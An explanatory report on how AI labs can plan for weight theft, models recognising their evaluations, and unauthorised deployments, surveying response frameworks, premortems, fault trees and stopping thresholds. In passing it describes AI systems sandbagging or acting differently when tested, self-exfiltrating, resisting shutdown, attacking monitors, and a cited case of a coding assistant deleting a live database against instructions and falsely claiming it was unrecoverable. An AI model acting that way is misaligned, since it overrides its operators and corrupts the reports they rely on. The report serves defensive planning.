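# Worst-case emergencies at AI labs and how to plan for them

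## What counts as an emergency at an AI lab

An emergency at an AI lab is an event that could do serious harm, often far outside the company, and that leaves the people responsible only hours or days to decide what to do. A lab is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. This report covers three such events: someone copies a model the company meant to keep private, testers find that a model recognises their tests, or a model turns out to be running where nobody authorised it. Planning for these emergencies is a young field that borrows its methods from others. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government would cope, drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where people also prepare for threats whose form and date they do not know.

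Suppose a lab's security engineer gets an automated alert at two in the morning. Over the past few hours, an employee's account has moved an unusual amount of data out of the storage that holds the lab's newest model. This may be an unannounced backup, or a theft that could still be in progress.

Someone has to decide whether to disconnect the storage from the network. That could stop a copy halfway, but it would also halt the work of every researcher, and perhaps every customer, who depends on the same machines, and it could alert a thief. Someone has to decide who may know, because the account doing the copying belongs to a colleague, who may be the thief or the thief's victim. Investigators need the logs before routine clean-up deletes them. By breakfast the chief executive must decide whether to call the government and which part of it, whether to warn other labs, and whether to keep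 selling the model while nobody knows who else has it. If the copying finished, someone must also work out what a stranger could do with the model once its safeguards are off, which the engineers who read server logs are unlikely to know.

A response plan specifies in advance who does what in a particular kind of emergency. Without one, the people on shift have to work this out during the emergency.

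### Weights, agents and tests

The thief in this example wants the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These files are the product of a great deal of computing power, data and research, so in some cases a thief gets the full use of a model for a tiny fraction of what its training cost, according to a definition that Wasil and colleagues adopt. Some developers publish their weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people who download such "open-weight" models can use and modify them without restriction. A thief can do the same with a model that its developer never meant to release.

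An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Labs test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it. Some of these tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others measure how it tends to behave when it has the chance to cheat or deceive. Labs use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

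Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Evaluation awareness is the part of this that lets a model tell a test from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, stating that it is a test, and acting on that recognition. A model may recognise a test without saying so or acting on it.

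### Three emergencies

A weight leak is any loss of exclusive control over model weights, whether through theft, an insider's disclosure or an accident. It cannot be undone, because a copy works as well as the original and a thief who returns one may keep another. Wasil and colleagues conclude that a government has few options after a leak and may need the cooperation of everyone who holds the weights. In their scenario, a leak also stops a lab's pause from protecting anyone. A US lab has built a model that it thinks is too dangerous to use even inside the company, and it wants to stop further work for some months until safeguards are ready. A foreign state then gets the weights, probably with an insider's help, and starts using the model to develop stronger ones.

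An evaluation finding is less dramatic. When testers discover that a model recognises their tests, nobody has been harmed, but the lab now has less reason to believe its results. The model might behave well because it is being tested, behave badly because it takes the scene for a simulation without consequences, or underperform on purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error can therefore run in either direction. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.0.

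A model's ability to tell a test from real use is arguably a research problem rather than an emergency. If most frontier models can do this to some degree, a lab cannot respond urgently to each new case, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend measuring the ability routinely. Recognising a test also does not always change a model's behaviour; *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. The finding becomes urgent when testers have reason to think that a model behaved differently because it recognised a test, and the lab had relied on that test to approve a release. If the model is unreleased, the deadline is the release date, which the lab can move. If customers already have the model, the lab must decide how far to restrict it without having seen it misbehave in use.

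An unauthorised deployment is one in which a model goes into use, or stays running, without approval from the people entitled to give it. Whoever finds it can often stop it by withdrawing access or switching off machines, though how hard that is depends a good deal on who started it.

The most ordinary unauthorized deployments are by staff or business partners. An engineer might connect an unreleased model to an internal tool because the approval queue is slow, or a partner might offer its customers a model that it had permission only to test. The lab knows these people, has contracts with them and can usually cut their access the same day. Outsiders are harder to stop. If they used a stolen password, the lab can cancel it. If they have the weights, the deployment is a consequence of a weight leak, and they can run the model on machines that the lab does not own and may never locate.

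The model itself may also start an emergency, for instance when an agent launches another copy of itself or leaves a process running after its task has ended. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends that labs watch the channels through which agents could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so.

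In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both if an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. If an outsider plants hidden instructions that lead the agent to do the same thing, the agencies do not treat it as a control incident, because somebody directed it. The damage may look identical, but responders should investigate the lab's own model in the first case and an intruder in the second, and they may have to start work before they know which case they are dealing with.

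It is also not settled how bad an event must be before a lab should treat it as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The study uses "loss of control" to mean that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. Planners call such a threshold a trigger, meaning an observable finding that starts a response plan. In the night-time example, the trigger might be a volume of data or the use of one particular account. If nobody has chosen a trigger beforehand, the engineer has to choose one alone while the chief executive is asleep.

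### Why a lab needs more than prevention

Prevention covers whatever makes an emergency less likely, such as encryption, staff vetting and sandboxes. Emergency response begins with the alert. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides it into containment, which halts the event, and neutralising the threat, which removes its cause. Recovery follows, when people restore normal work, repair the damage and learn from what happened. Gruetzemacher is writing about global catastrophes, with power grids shut down on purpose, but the order matters just as much inside one company. If a lab reconnects its storage after a theft before finding out how the thief got in, it is still exposed to the same attack.

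According to Gruetzemacher, the literature deals almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. There is a reasonable argument for emphasizing prevention, at least for the theft of model weights. Wasil and colleagues argue that most of the preparation should go into stopping the theft, because stolen weights can't be recovered. They list steps for a government's first 48 hours after signs that AI-driven research is running out of control (halting development, securing the weights, and bringing AI and national-security experts together), but they give no such list for stolen weights.

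A lab can still limit the harm from a theft of its model weights, even though it cannot make stolen weights secret again. If an alert comes while the weights are still being copied, a fast decision can keep some or all of them from being stolen. After a completed theft, the lab knows things that no government does, such as which version was stolen, what it can do and which safeguards a thief could remove. How well others can defend themselves depends on how soon the lab shares this information. A response can therefore still reduce what planners call downstream risk, which is harm that follows later from an emergency, often through other people's actions.

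Prevention also looks weaker than the argument requires. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it, so it deserves only moderate weight. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives a harsher summary of the same report, placing both companies below level 3.

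Insiders are a separate problem because a lab has to give some people access. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge concerns eavesdropping, not model weights, and no court has ruled on it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

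If a break-in is a real possibility, planning for its aftermath is worth the small expense. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, gathered the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. Incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, where a national strategy to deter theft ranked first.

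A plan helps only if people can carry it out in time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that the failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. For both reasons, labs should plan their response rather than improvise. Some of that response has to be automatic, with people deciding beforehand what the automated systems will cut off.

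### What the evidence can bear

No lab is known to have suffered a catastrophe of any of these three kinds, so planners have only indirect evidence. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

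Expert analysis is the most plentiful material, and much of it consists of scenarios. Planners can use a good scenario to work out what they would need to know and whom they would need to call, but not how likely the event is. Wasil and colleagues, for example, describe their own takeover scenario as quite unlikely in its particulars. Some experts also have commercial interests. Three of the researchers behind Gekker and colleagues' agenda work for a company that tests and audits AI security, and several of the recommendations could enlarge its market. They disclose this at length, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that it had influenced the agenda.

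Real incidents, including those in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their limits, show what people did under pressure. But outsiders see only the cases that somebody detected and chose to disclose, often late. For example, Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an event of 18 July that Anthropic made public on 9 October. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so a response that worked may have done so only because the case was easy.

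Experiments let researchers vary one thing at a time, but in an artificial setting. Li and colleagues asked their models directly whether a transcript came from a test, which measures the ability to recognise a test but not whether a model would consider the question unprompted. Work on loss of control has the same gap. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) observes that existing studies do not establish which combination of warning signs would distinguish a system approaching loss of control from an isolated failure in one test setting.

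Published plans and laws are easy to compare, but they can easily be overrated because they record only what a company has promised or a legislature requires. Some promises commit the company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down xAI's incident procedures for wording such as "may" and "if we determine it is warranted". This wording allows xAI to shut down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely, but doesn't require it to.

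Tabletop exercises, in which the people responsible talk through a fictional emergency step by step, come closer to showing how people would act. They can expose a missing telephone number or two managers who each believe the other is in charge. But the players know nothing is at stake, and the organisers have chosen an emergency that can be worked through in an afternoon.

Older industries, unlike AI labs, have a record of real disasters and of the plans that worked or failed in them, but it is hard to know how much of that record applies to AI labs. Gruetzemacher uses stock exchanges' automatic trading halts and nuclear reactors' emergency shutdowns as models for handling accidental losses of control, which end once somebody breaks the chain of events. He does not think these measures are enough against an adversary that adapts to each countermeasure, and a thief with a copy of the weights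 is such an adversary.

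## How to imagine worst cases and trace their consequences

A lab needs to plan for disasters before they happen, so it has to work from imagined events. Engineers, bankers and psychologists have developed several methods for imagining such events with some discipline. Most of these methods work backwards from a disaster to its causes, check each part of a system for ways it could fail, or trace an event forwards to its consequences.

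### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and then explains why. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the steps that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. A leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally leave unsaid out of politeness or office politics. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

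In an exercise at a lab, the leader might announce that the newest model has been on a public file-sharing site for a week. An engineer might write that a contractor's account still worked after the contract ended, and a lawyer might write that the company spent two days arguing over whether it had to tell the government. Treating the leak as a given helps because the people who built the defences might well defend them if asked whether the weights could leak.

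The best-known evidence for the method is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", or imagining that a future event has already happened. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, but Klein cited the experiment as showing a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons. Collins points out this discrepancy.

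Several later experiments measured confidence instead. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five ways of evaluating it. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students suggested improvements, confidence also rose most in the premortem group.

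Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with a cybersecurity scenario, in which a university responds to a possible breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between people who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

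Lowering people's confidence in a plan helps only if they were overconfident. A lab needs to know whether a premortem turns up the scenarios that matter, and the best evidence on this comes from an experiment based on a real torpedo project. Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. A panel of senior faculty could then check the teams' lists against the serious risks that the real project had missed. Collins reports that the premortem teams were better at finding these risks, and that they also produced more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible.

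This result is encouraging, but it comes from one project with one known outcome and about 20 teams. Nobody can score a lab's premortem this way without a real catastrophe to compare it with. The experiments give decent evidence that a premortem produces more candidate scenarios and makes people less sure of their plans, but only slight evidence that the list will include the most important scenario.

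Premortems may also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led participants to blame their imagined failures on factors such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

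The equivalent at a lab would be to blame an imagined theft on skilled foreign spies rather than on a password that six people shared. The effect may be weaker in a team, where colleagues from other departments will readily point out one's mistakes. A leader could also ask everyone to name at least one cause within their own team's control, though Gandhi did not test this.

### Reverse stress testing

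A reverse stress test assumes that a bank has failed and works backward to identify the shocks that could have caused the failure, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and estimates the damage. Bank regulators use reverse stress tests, but the method can also be applied outside finance.

A lab would start by defining ruin precisely. Suppose ruin means having to withdraw its main model from every customer without being able to say when it will return. The team then asks what must have happened just before that. Perhaps the model did serious harm by behaving in a way it never had in testing. Before that, a committee approved the release based on those tests, which the model had recognised as tests. Before that, nobody had compared the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. The team can stop there, because this is something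 it can check this week.

This resembles a premortem, but the definition of ruin requires people to estimate quantities, such as how many days the company could survive without its main model. If it could survive ten days, a containment plan that might take a month will create pressure to restart the model early, and the board should know that before it approves the plan.

### HAZOP and STPA

Premortems and reverse stress tests depend on what participants happen to think of. Structured hazard analysis is more tedious but more thorough. One example is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s. A team divides a process into small sections and writes down what each section is supposed to do. It then applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than", to each section. For every deviation that makes sense,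 the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and what remains to be done.

One rule might be that a system withdraws an AI agent's access when its task ends. Applied to this rule, "no" means the access stays open indefinitely. "Late" means the agent keeps working for another hour with nobody watching. "Other than" means the system cuts off a different team's agent, perhaps one that was running a customer's payroll. These failures are undramatic, but an unauthorised deployment could easily start with the first.

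System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of work by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each command, they consider four kinds of failure: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out how each failure could happen.

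If the command is "shut down the model", the engineer on duty might not give it because they think only the chief executive may. The shutdown might also end too soon because a sales manager restarts the model before investigators have found the cause. STPA also suits evaluation awareness well because it treats test results as feedback, which can be wrong even when the testers, the software and the release committee all did their jobs.

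HAZOP and STPA both need a detailed description of the system. A lab can describe its approval process or access controls in enough detail, but not the inside of a frontier model, because nobody can list the intended function of each part. The methods therefore work better for analyzing the systems and people around a model than for analyzing what the model itself might do. The premortem experiments don't show whether HAZOP or STPA would find more of the scenarios that matter.

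### Three ways to sort AI scenarios

A lab that uses these methods will have far more scenarios than it can write plans for, so it has to group them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each suited to a different decision.

Wasil and colleagues group scenarios by the source of the threat: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they write a plausible story, ask how the US government would detect and respond to the danger, and list the gaps. They don't claim that the stories cover every form a threat could take.

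A story can still expose a specific gap. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried enough to warn the government but do not know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. In the same story, the model can tell when it is being evaluated, and the safety team fears it may soon copy itself to an outside data centre. A lab that gives the evaluation finding and the possible unauthorised deployment to separate teams with separate plans could miss that they are part of one chain of events.

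Gruetzemacher sorts scenarios by the response they would require. He separates adversarial losses of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, and draws a two-by-two matrix for each. One axis of both matrices is entrenchment, or how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. In adversarial cases the other axis is the system's strategic capability, and in accidental cases it is the speed of events and how tightly the systems are coupled.

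| Type of case | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, high capability | "Self-exfiltration window": a system has just become independent but still relies on machines that people can identify | "Rogue AI": a sophisticated system actively resists control and has prepared for countermeasures |
| Adversarial, low capability | "Nuisance rogue": a system resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | "ARA swarm": many simple agents copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices |
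| Accidental, fast | "Cascade event": a failure spreads between AI systems faster than people can follow | "Emergent autonomous dynamics": interacting systems produce what looks like an attack, without any intent |
| Accidental, slow | "Sub-LOC": oversight has weakened, but there is a clear way to restore it | "Slow capture": over years, people come to depend on AI and lose the skills to manage without it |

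Gruetzemacher adds three severity classes. Class 0 events require at most disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 events require restrictions on networks or computing clusters, and Class 2 events require shutting down infrastructure such as power. A lab can carry out only the Class 0 measures on its own, so its plan should specify whom it would call when those are not enough. A lab should also act quickly in the self-exfiltration window, because a system that gains a wider foothold moves into the column of the matrix where containment is much harder.

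Responders must know whether a case is adversarial or accidental before they can choose a matrix, but they may not find out until the end, particularly if an accident looks like an attack. Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detection and verification. It also has no category for human thieves, so a lab would need another framework for weight leaks.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, sorts loss-of-control risks by warning signs. It borrows a method that intelligence analysts used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An indicator is a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation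 (competently pursuing the wrong goal) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. The researchers drew them up from interviews, two tabletop exercises and four closed-door discussions with AI companies and outside experts.

Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The levels are hard to apply as triggers. In one of the report's own cases, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

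Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. An isolated incident in real use belongs at level 2. But the description of level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm and widespread incidents. It is unclear how many of these conditions must hold, so two duty officers could assign the same case to different levels. A lab that adopts the scheme should settle this in advance, perhaps by choosing one observable finding for each level.

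Warning signs are also useful only if they predict something. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* scored 13 models on three factors: motives that diverge from what people intended, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. It multiplied the scores, so a model that is low on any one factor gets a low overall score. It then put the models through 400 simulated cases. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.57 across individual scenarios, so the score seems a better guide to which models fail often than to which scenarios they will fail in. The paper built its simulations around the traits it had scored, so some agreement was likely from the start, and a real emergency might have little to do with those traits.

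### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Once a lab has chosen a scenario, it can diagram its causes and consequences. A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. An "or" gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them must occur together. A leak of model weights could come from an outsider, an insider or an accident, so an "or" gate connects these causes. The outsider succeeds only if they get into the storage and the alarm fails, so an "and" gate connects those two events.

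If those two failures are independent and each has a 0.1 chance, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. But if the same administrator account can open the storage and switch off the alarm, a thief who steals that account can do both. The chance of both failures could then be close to 0.1, about ten times what planners would estimate if they treated the failures as independent.

An event tree works forward from an event to its consequences, whereas a fault tree works back to its causes. The event tree branches at each point where things could go differently. To estimate the probability of harm, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in harm. A bow-tie diagram combines the two trees, with the event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts mark preventive barriers on the left and response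 barriers on the right, so a lab can easily see if it has many ways to prevent the event but none to respond to it.

All inputs to the event tree below are invented for illustration. It starts after a thief has copied a model's weights. The copy stays private with probability 0.7, and somebody posts it publicly with probability 0.3. In either case, someone removes the safeguards with probability 0.9. Once the safeguards are gone, the probability of a serious attempt at misuse is 0.1 if the copy is private and 0.4 if it is public, because many more people then have the model. The tree assumes no serious attempt occurs if the safeguards stay in place.

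| Path to a serious misuse attempt | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The copy stays private | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.063 |
| Somebody posts the copy | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.108 |
| Total | | 0.171 |

Public posting is the less likely branch, but it accounts for 63% of the total. A lab that planned only for the most likely outcome, a thief who keeps the copy, would miss most of the risk. If the lab could halve the chance of posting to 0.15, the total would fall by about a quarter, to 0.131. The reduction is limited because whoever holds an unposted copy could still misuse it.

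This suggests that someone should have the job of watching for the weights online, and that the lab should find out in advance whom to call at the main hosting sites, since a takedown achieves little once thousands of people have the file. Halving the chance that someone removes the safeguards would help even more, because it would halve the total, but a lab has no obvious way to do that after a theft. The lab can also warn likely targets, which would help on both branches.

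These conclusions depend on guessed probabilities. Suppose the chance of misuse in the private branch is 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the thief is a hostile government. The total rises to 0.234, the private branch now accounts for 54% of it, and halving the chance of posting cuts the total by only about 12%. Nobody has good data for choosing between 0.1 and 0.2. Real leaks offer some guidance on how often stolen or leaked weights become public, but there are too few to establish a reliable rate.

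The tree also counts attempts without weighing the harm they do. With the original numbers, if an attempt by a private holder did twice as much damage on average as one by a member of the public, the private branch would account for more than half of the expected harm. A lab should therefore ask several people to fill in the tree separately and see whether their answers lead to the same decision. If so, the exact numbers matter little; otherwise, the lab knows which number to investigate.

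## What a response plan has to settle in advance

After a lab chooses which scenarios need a plan, it has to decide who will respond to each one, what evidence they need before acting, and what powers they will have. Researchers and government agencies have published designs for such plans, mostly by adapting methods from cybersecurity. These designs rest on expert reasoning and invented examples, not on evidence that labs did better by following them.

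### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published the most official of these designs on 16 October 2026. It has ten voluntary practices, which range from preparing for an incident to disclosing it publicly.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
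| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI as it exists today. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines SI as the technologies US law already calls artificial intelligence. An "SI control incident" can therefore involve a fairly ordinary AI agent.

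The limits the agent breaches may be written or unwritten, and the harm need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that make unauthorised payments or move machinery.

Because a control incident must be uninstructed, the definition excludes prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions someone has planted in material it reads, such as a web page. The agencies also exclude models with deliberate backdoors. The person who gets the alert usually can't tell a prompt injection from a control incident, so a plan should prescribe the same first steps for both.

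The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That gives a lab a reason to read them even if it doubts some of the advice.

### Triggers, severity levels and authority

The preparations the agencies recommend start with the controls around an agent. A lab should give each agent only the access its task requires, restrict it to a fixed list of network addresses where possible, and run it on single-use machines. The agencies also tell labs to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls frequently. A lab therefore needs to know what it will do after a breach. The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, with software that enforces the policy automatically.

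They also want labs to write down indicators and severity scores, but they leave work on the scores themselves for later. Until then each lab has to invent its own. For a night-time alert that an employee's account is copying a model, a simple version might look like this:

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An account moves an unusual amount of data out of model storage | Engineer on shift | Suspend the account |
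| Medium | Nobody can confirm within 15 minutes that the transfer is legitimate | Security lead on duty | Disconnect the storage |
| High | Logs suggest that a complete copy has left the company | Chief executive, or a named deputy | Call the government and decide whether to withdraw the model |

These triggers and times are invented, but a real plan, like this one, needs triggers that staff can observe and an owner for each decision who is awake or has a deputy.

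A trigger also depends on working monitors. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network, and keeping agents away from the monitors and their logs. They also suggest planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. A canary makes a good trigger because an agent that keeps to its task has little reason to touch one. The agencies also want labs to attack their own monitors, partly because a model's output might contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

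Somebody has to sort the alerts that monitoring produces. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for labs whose released models turn out to be dangerous, distinguishes real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity that looks suspicious, such as a planned security test. It recommends adjusting the monitoring rules after each mistake, because staff who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

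O'Brien and colleagues want a plan to define who may restrict a model, so that restrictions happen when they are necessary and only then. They decline to recommend how a company should divide this authority, but one of their fictional cases suggests what they have in mind. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers stop making sense. Over the next hour the figure rises to 30%, and a preset limit then cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By five, the security team has concluded that somebody hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The team later learns that the problem came from the model itself, one copy of which had been taking computing power from the others.

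Under the plan, the leader did not need to know the cause before acting, because the risk was high, the problem was large, and nobody could explain it.

Planners should work out what a trigger measures before they choose a number for it. The preset limit in this case trips when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because software uses the rest. Even if every user who saw a bad answer complained, the limit would not trip until about 30% of all answers were bad. A lab that wanted to act at 10% would have to set the limit at 1%.

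### From one user to the whole model

Most emergencies require less than a complete shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of "deployment correction", which a lab can combine and apply either manually or automatically.

| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a suspicious group, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts or the number of users |
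| Limit capabilities or features | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from retraining the model |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market, cut its power or destroy it |

In another fictional case, journalists discover that people are using a company's agents to destabilise a small country. The company had recently raised its cap on prompts, which made long-running agents practical. It restores the old cap for several months while it identifies the people responsible, exempting only approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services.

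Narrow measures can also fail. In a third case, one company's model leaks, and strangers use it to get past the safeguards of a second company's more capable model. The second company considers serving only approved customers, but it withdraws the model completely because it decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A lab therefore needs a plan for leaks of its competitors' models as well as its own.

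All these measures depend on customers reaching the model through the developer's own service. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights, because nobody can enforce the restrictions on people who hold a copy. The same problem arises with stolen weights, though a lab might still restrict its own version to stop the thief from studying the safeguards.

Agents can also be hard to stop, a problem the 2023 framework treats only briefly. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several tools and connected services. Responders also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions, which they can do quickly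 only if somebody has kept a list of them.

Customers need preparation too. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that labs and customers whose work affects safety agree on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also want contracts to allow emergency restrictions. Otherwise a promise to keep the service running, say, 99.9% of the time could pressure a lab to restore a dangerous model.

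### When to stop

Whoever has the authority to stop a model must still decide how sure to be before stopping it. In slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised companies to draw up a decision tree for containment before an incident and to ask what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Simple arithmetic can make that question more precise.

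Suppose that stopping the model costs C, whether or not the alarm is true. If the alarm is true, the emergency will cause a loss of L, and stopping averts a fraction e of that loss. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. If the lab carries on, its expected loss is pL. If it stops, it pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Stopping is cheaper when C is less than peL, which means when

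p > C/(eL).

Suppose C is $5 million, L is $2 billion and e is 0.5. The threshold is then $5 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.5%. The lab should stop the model even if it thinks there is a 99% chance that the alarm is false.

Now suppose the engineer has no authority to act and spends several hours trying to reach the chief executive. By then stopping would avert only 5% of the loss, so e is 0.05 and the threshold is 5%. An alarm with a 2% chance of being true would have justified stopping at once, because the lab would have spent $5 million to avert an expected loss of $20 million. After the delay, the same $5 million averts an expected loss of only $2 million, so the lab should carry on unless it has learned something new.

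Stopping at once can be the better choice even if the lab would use those hours to investigate. Suppose a free investigation would establish for certain whether the alarm is true, and the lab would stop only if it is. Waiting then has an expected loss of p(C + 0.95L), compared with C + 0.5pL for stopping at once. The two are equal when p is C/(C + 0.45L), or about 0.55%. Above that probability, the lab should stop first and investigate afterwards.

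This result depends on how quickly the chance to limit the damage disappears. If waiting reduces e only from 0.5 to 0.45, the lab should investigate first unless the alarm has more than about a 4.8% chance of being true. A theft in progress is closer to the first example, because more of the file escapes every minute. When testers find that an unreleased model recognises their tests, the lab can usually take a few days to investigate, since customers don't have the model yet. The argument for letting junior staff act alone is therefore strong for thefts and runaway agents but weak for most evaluation findings.

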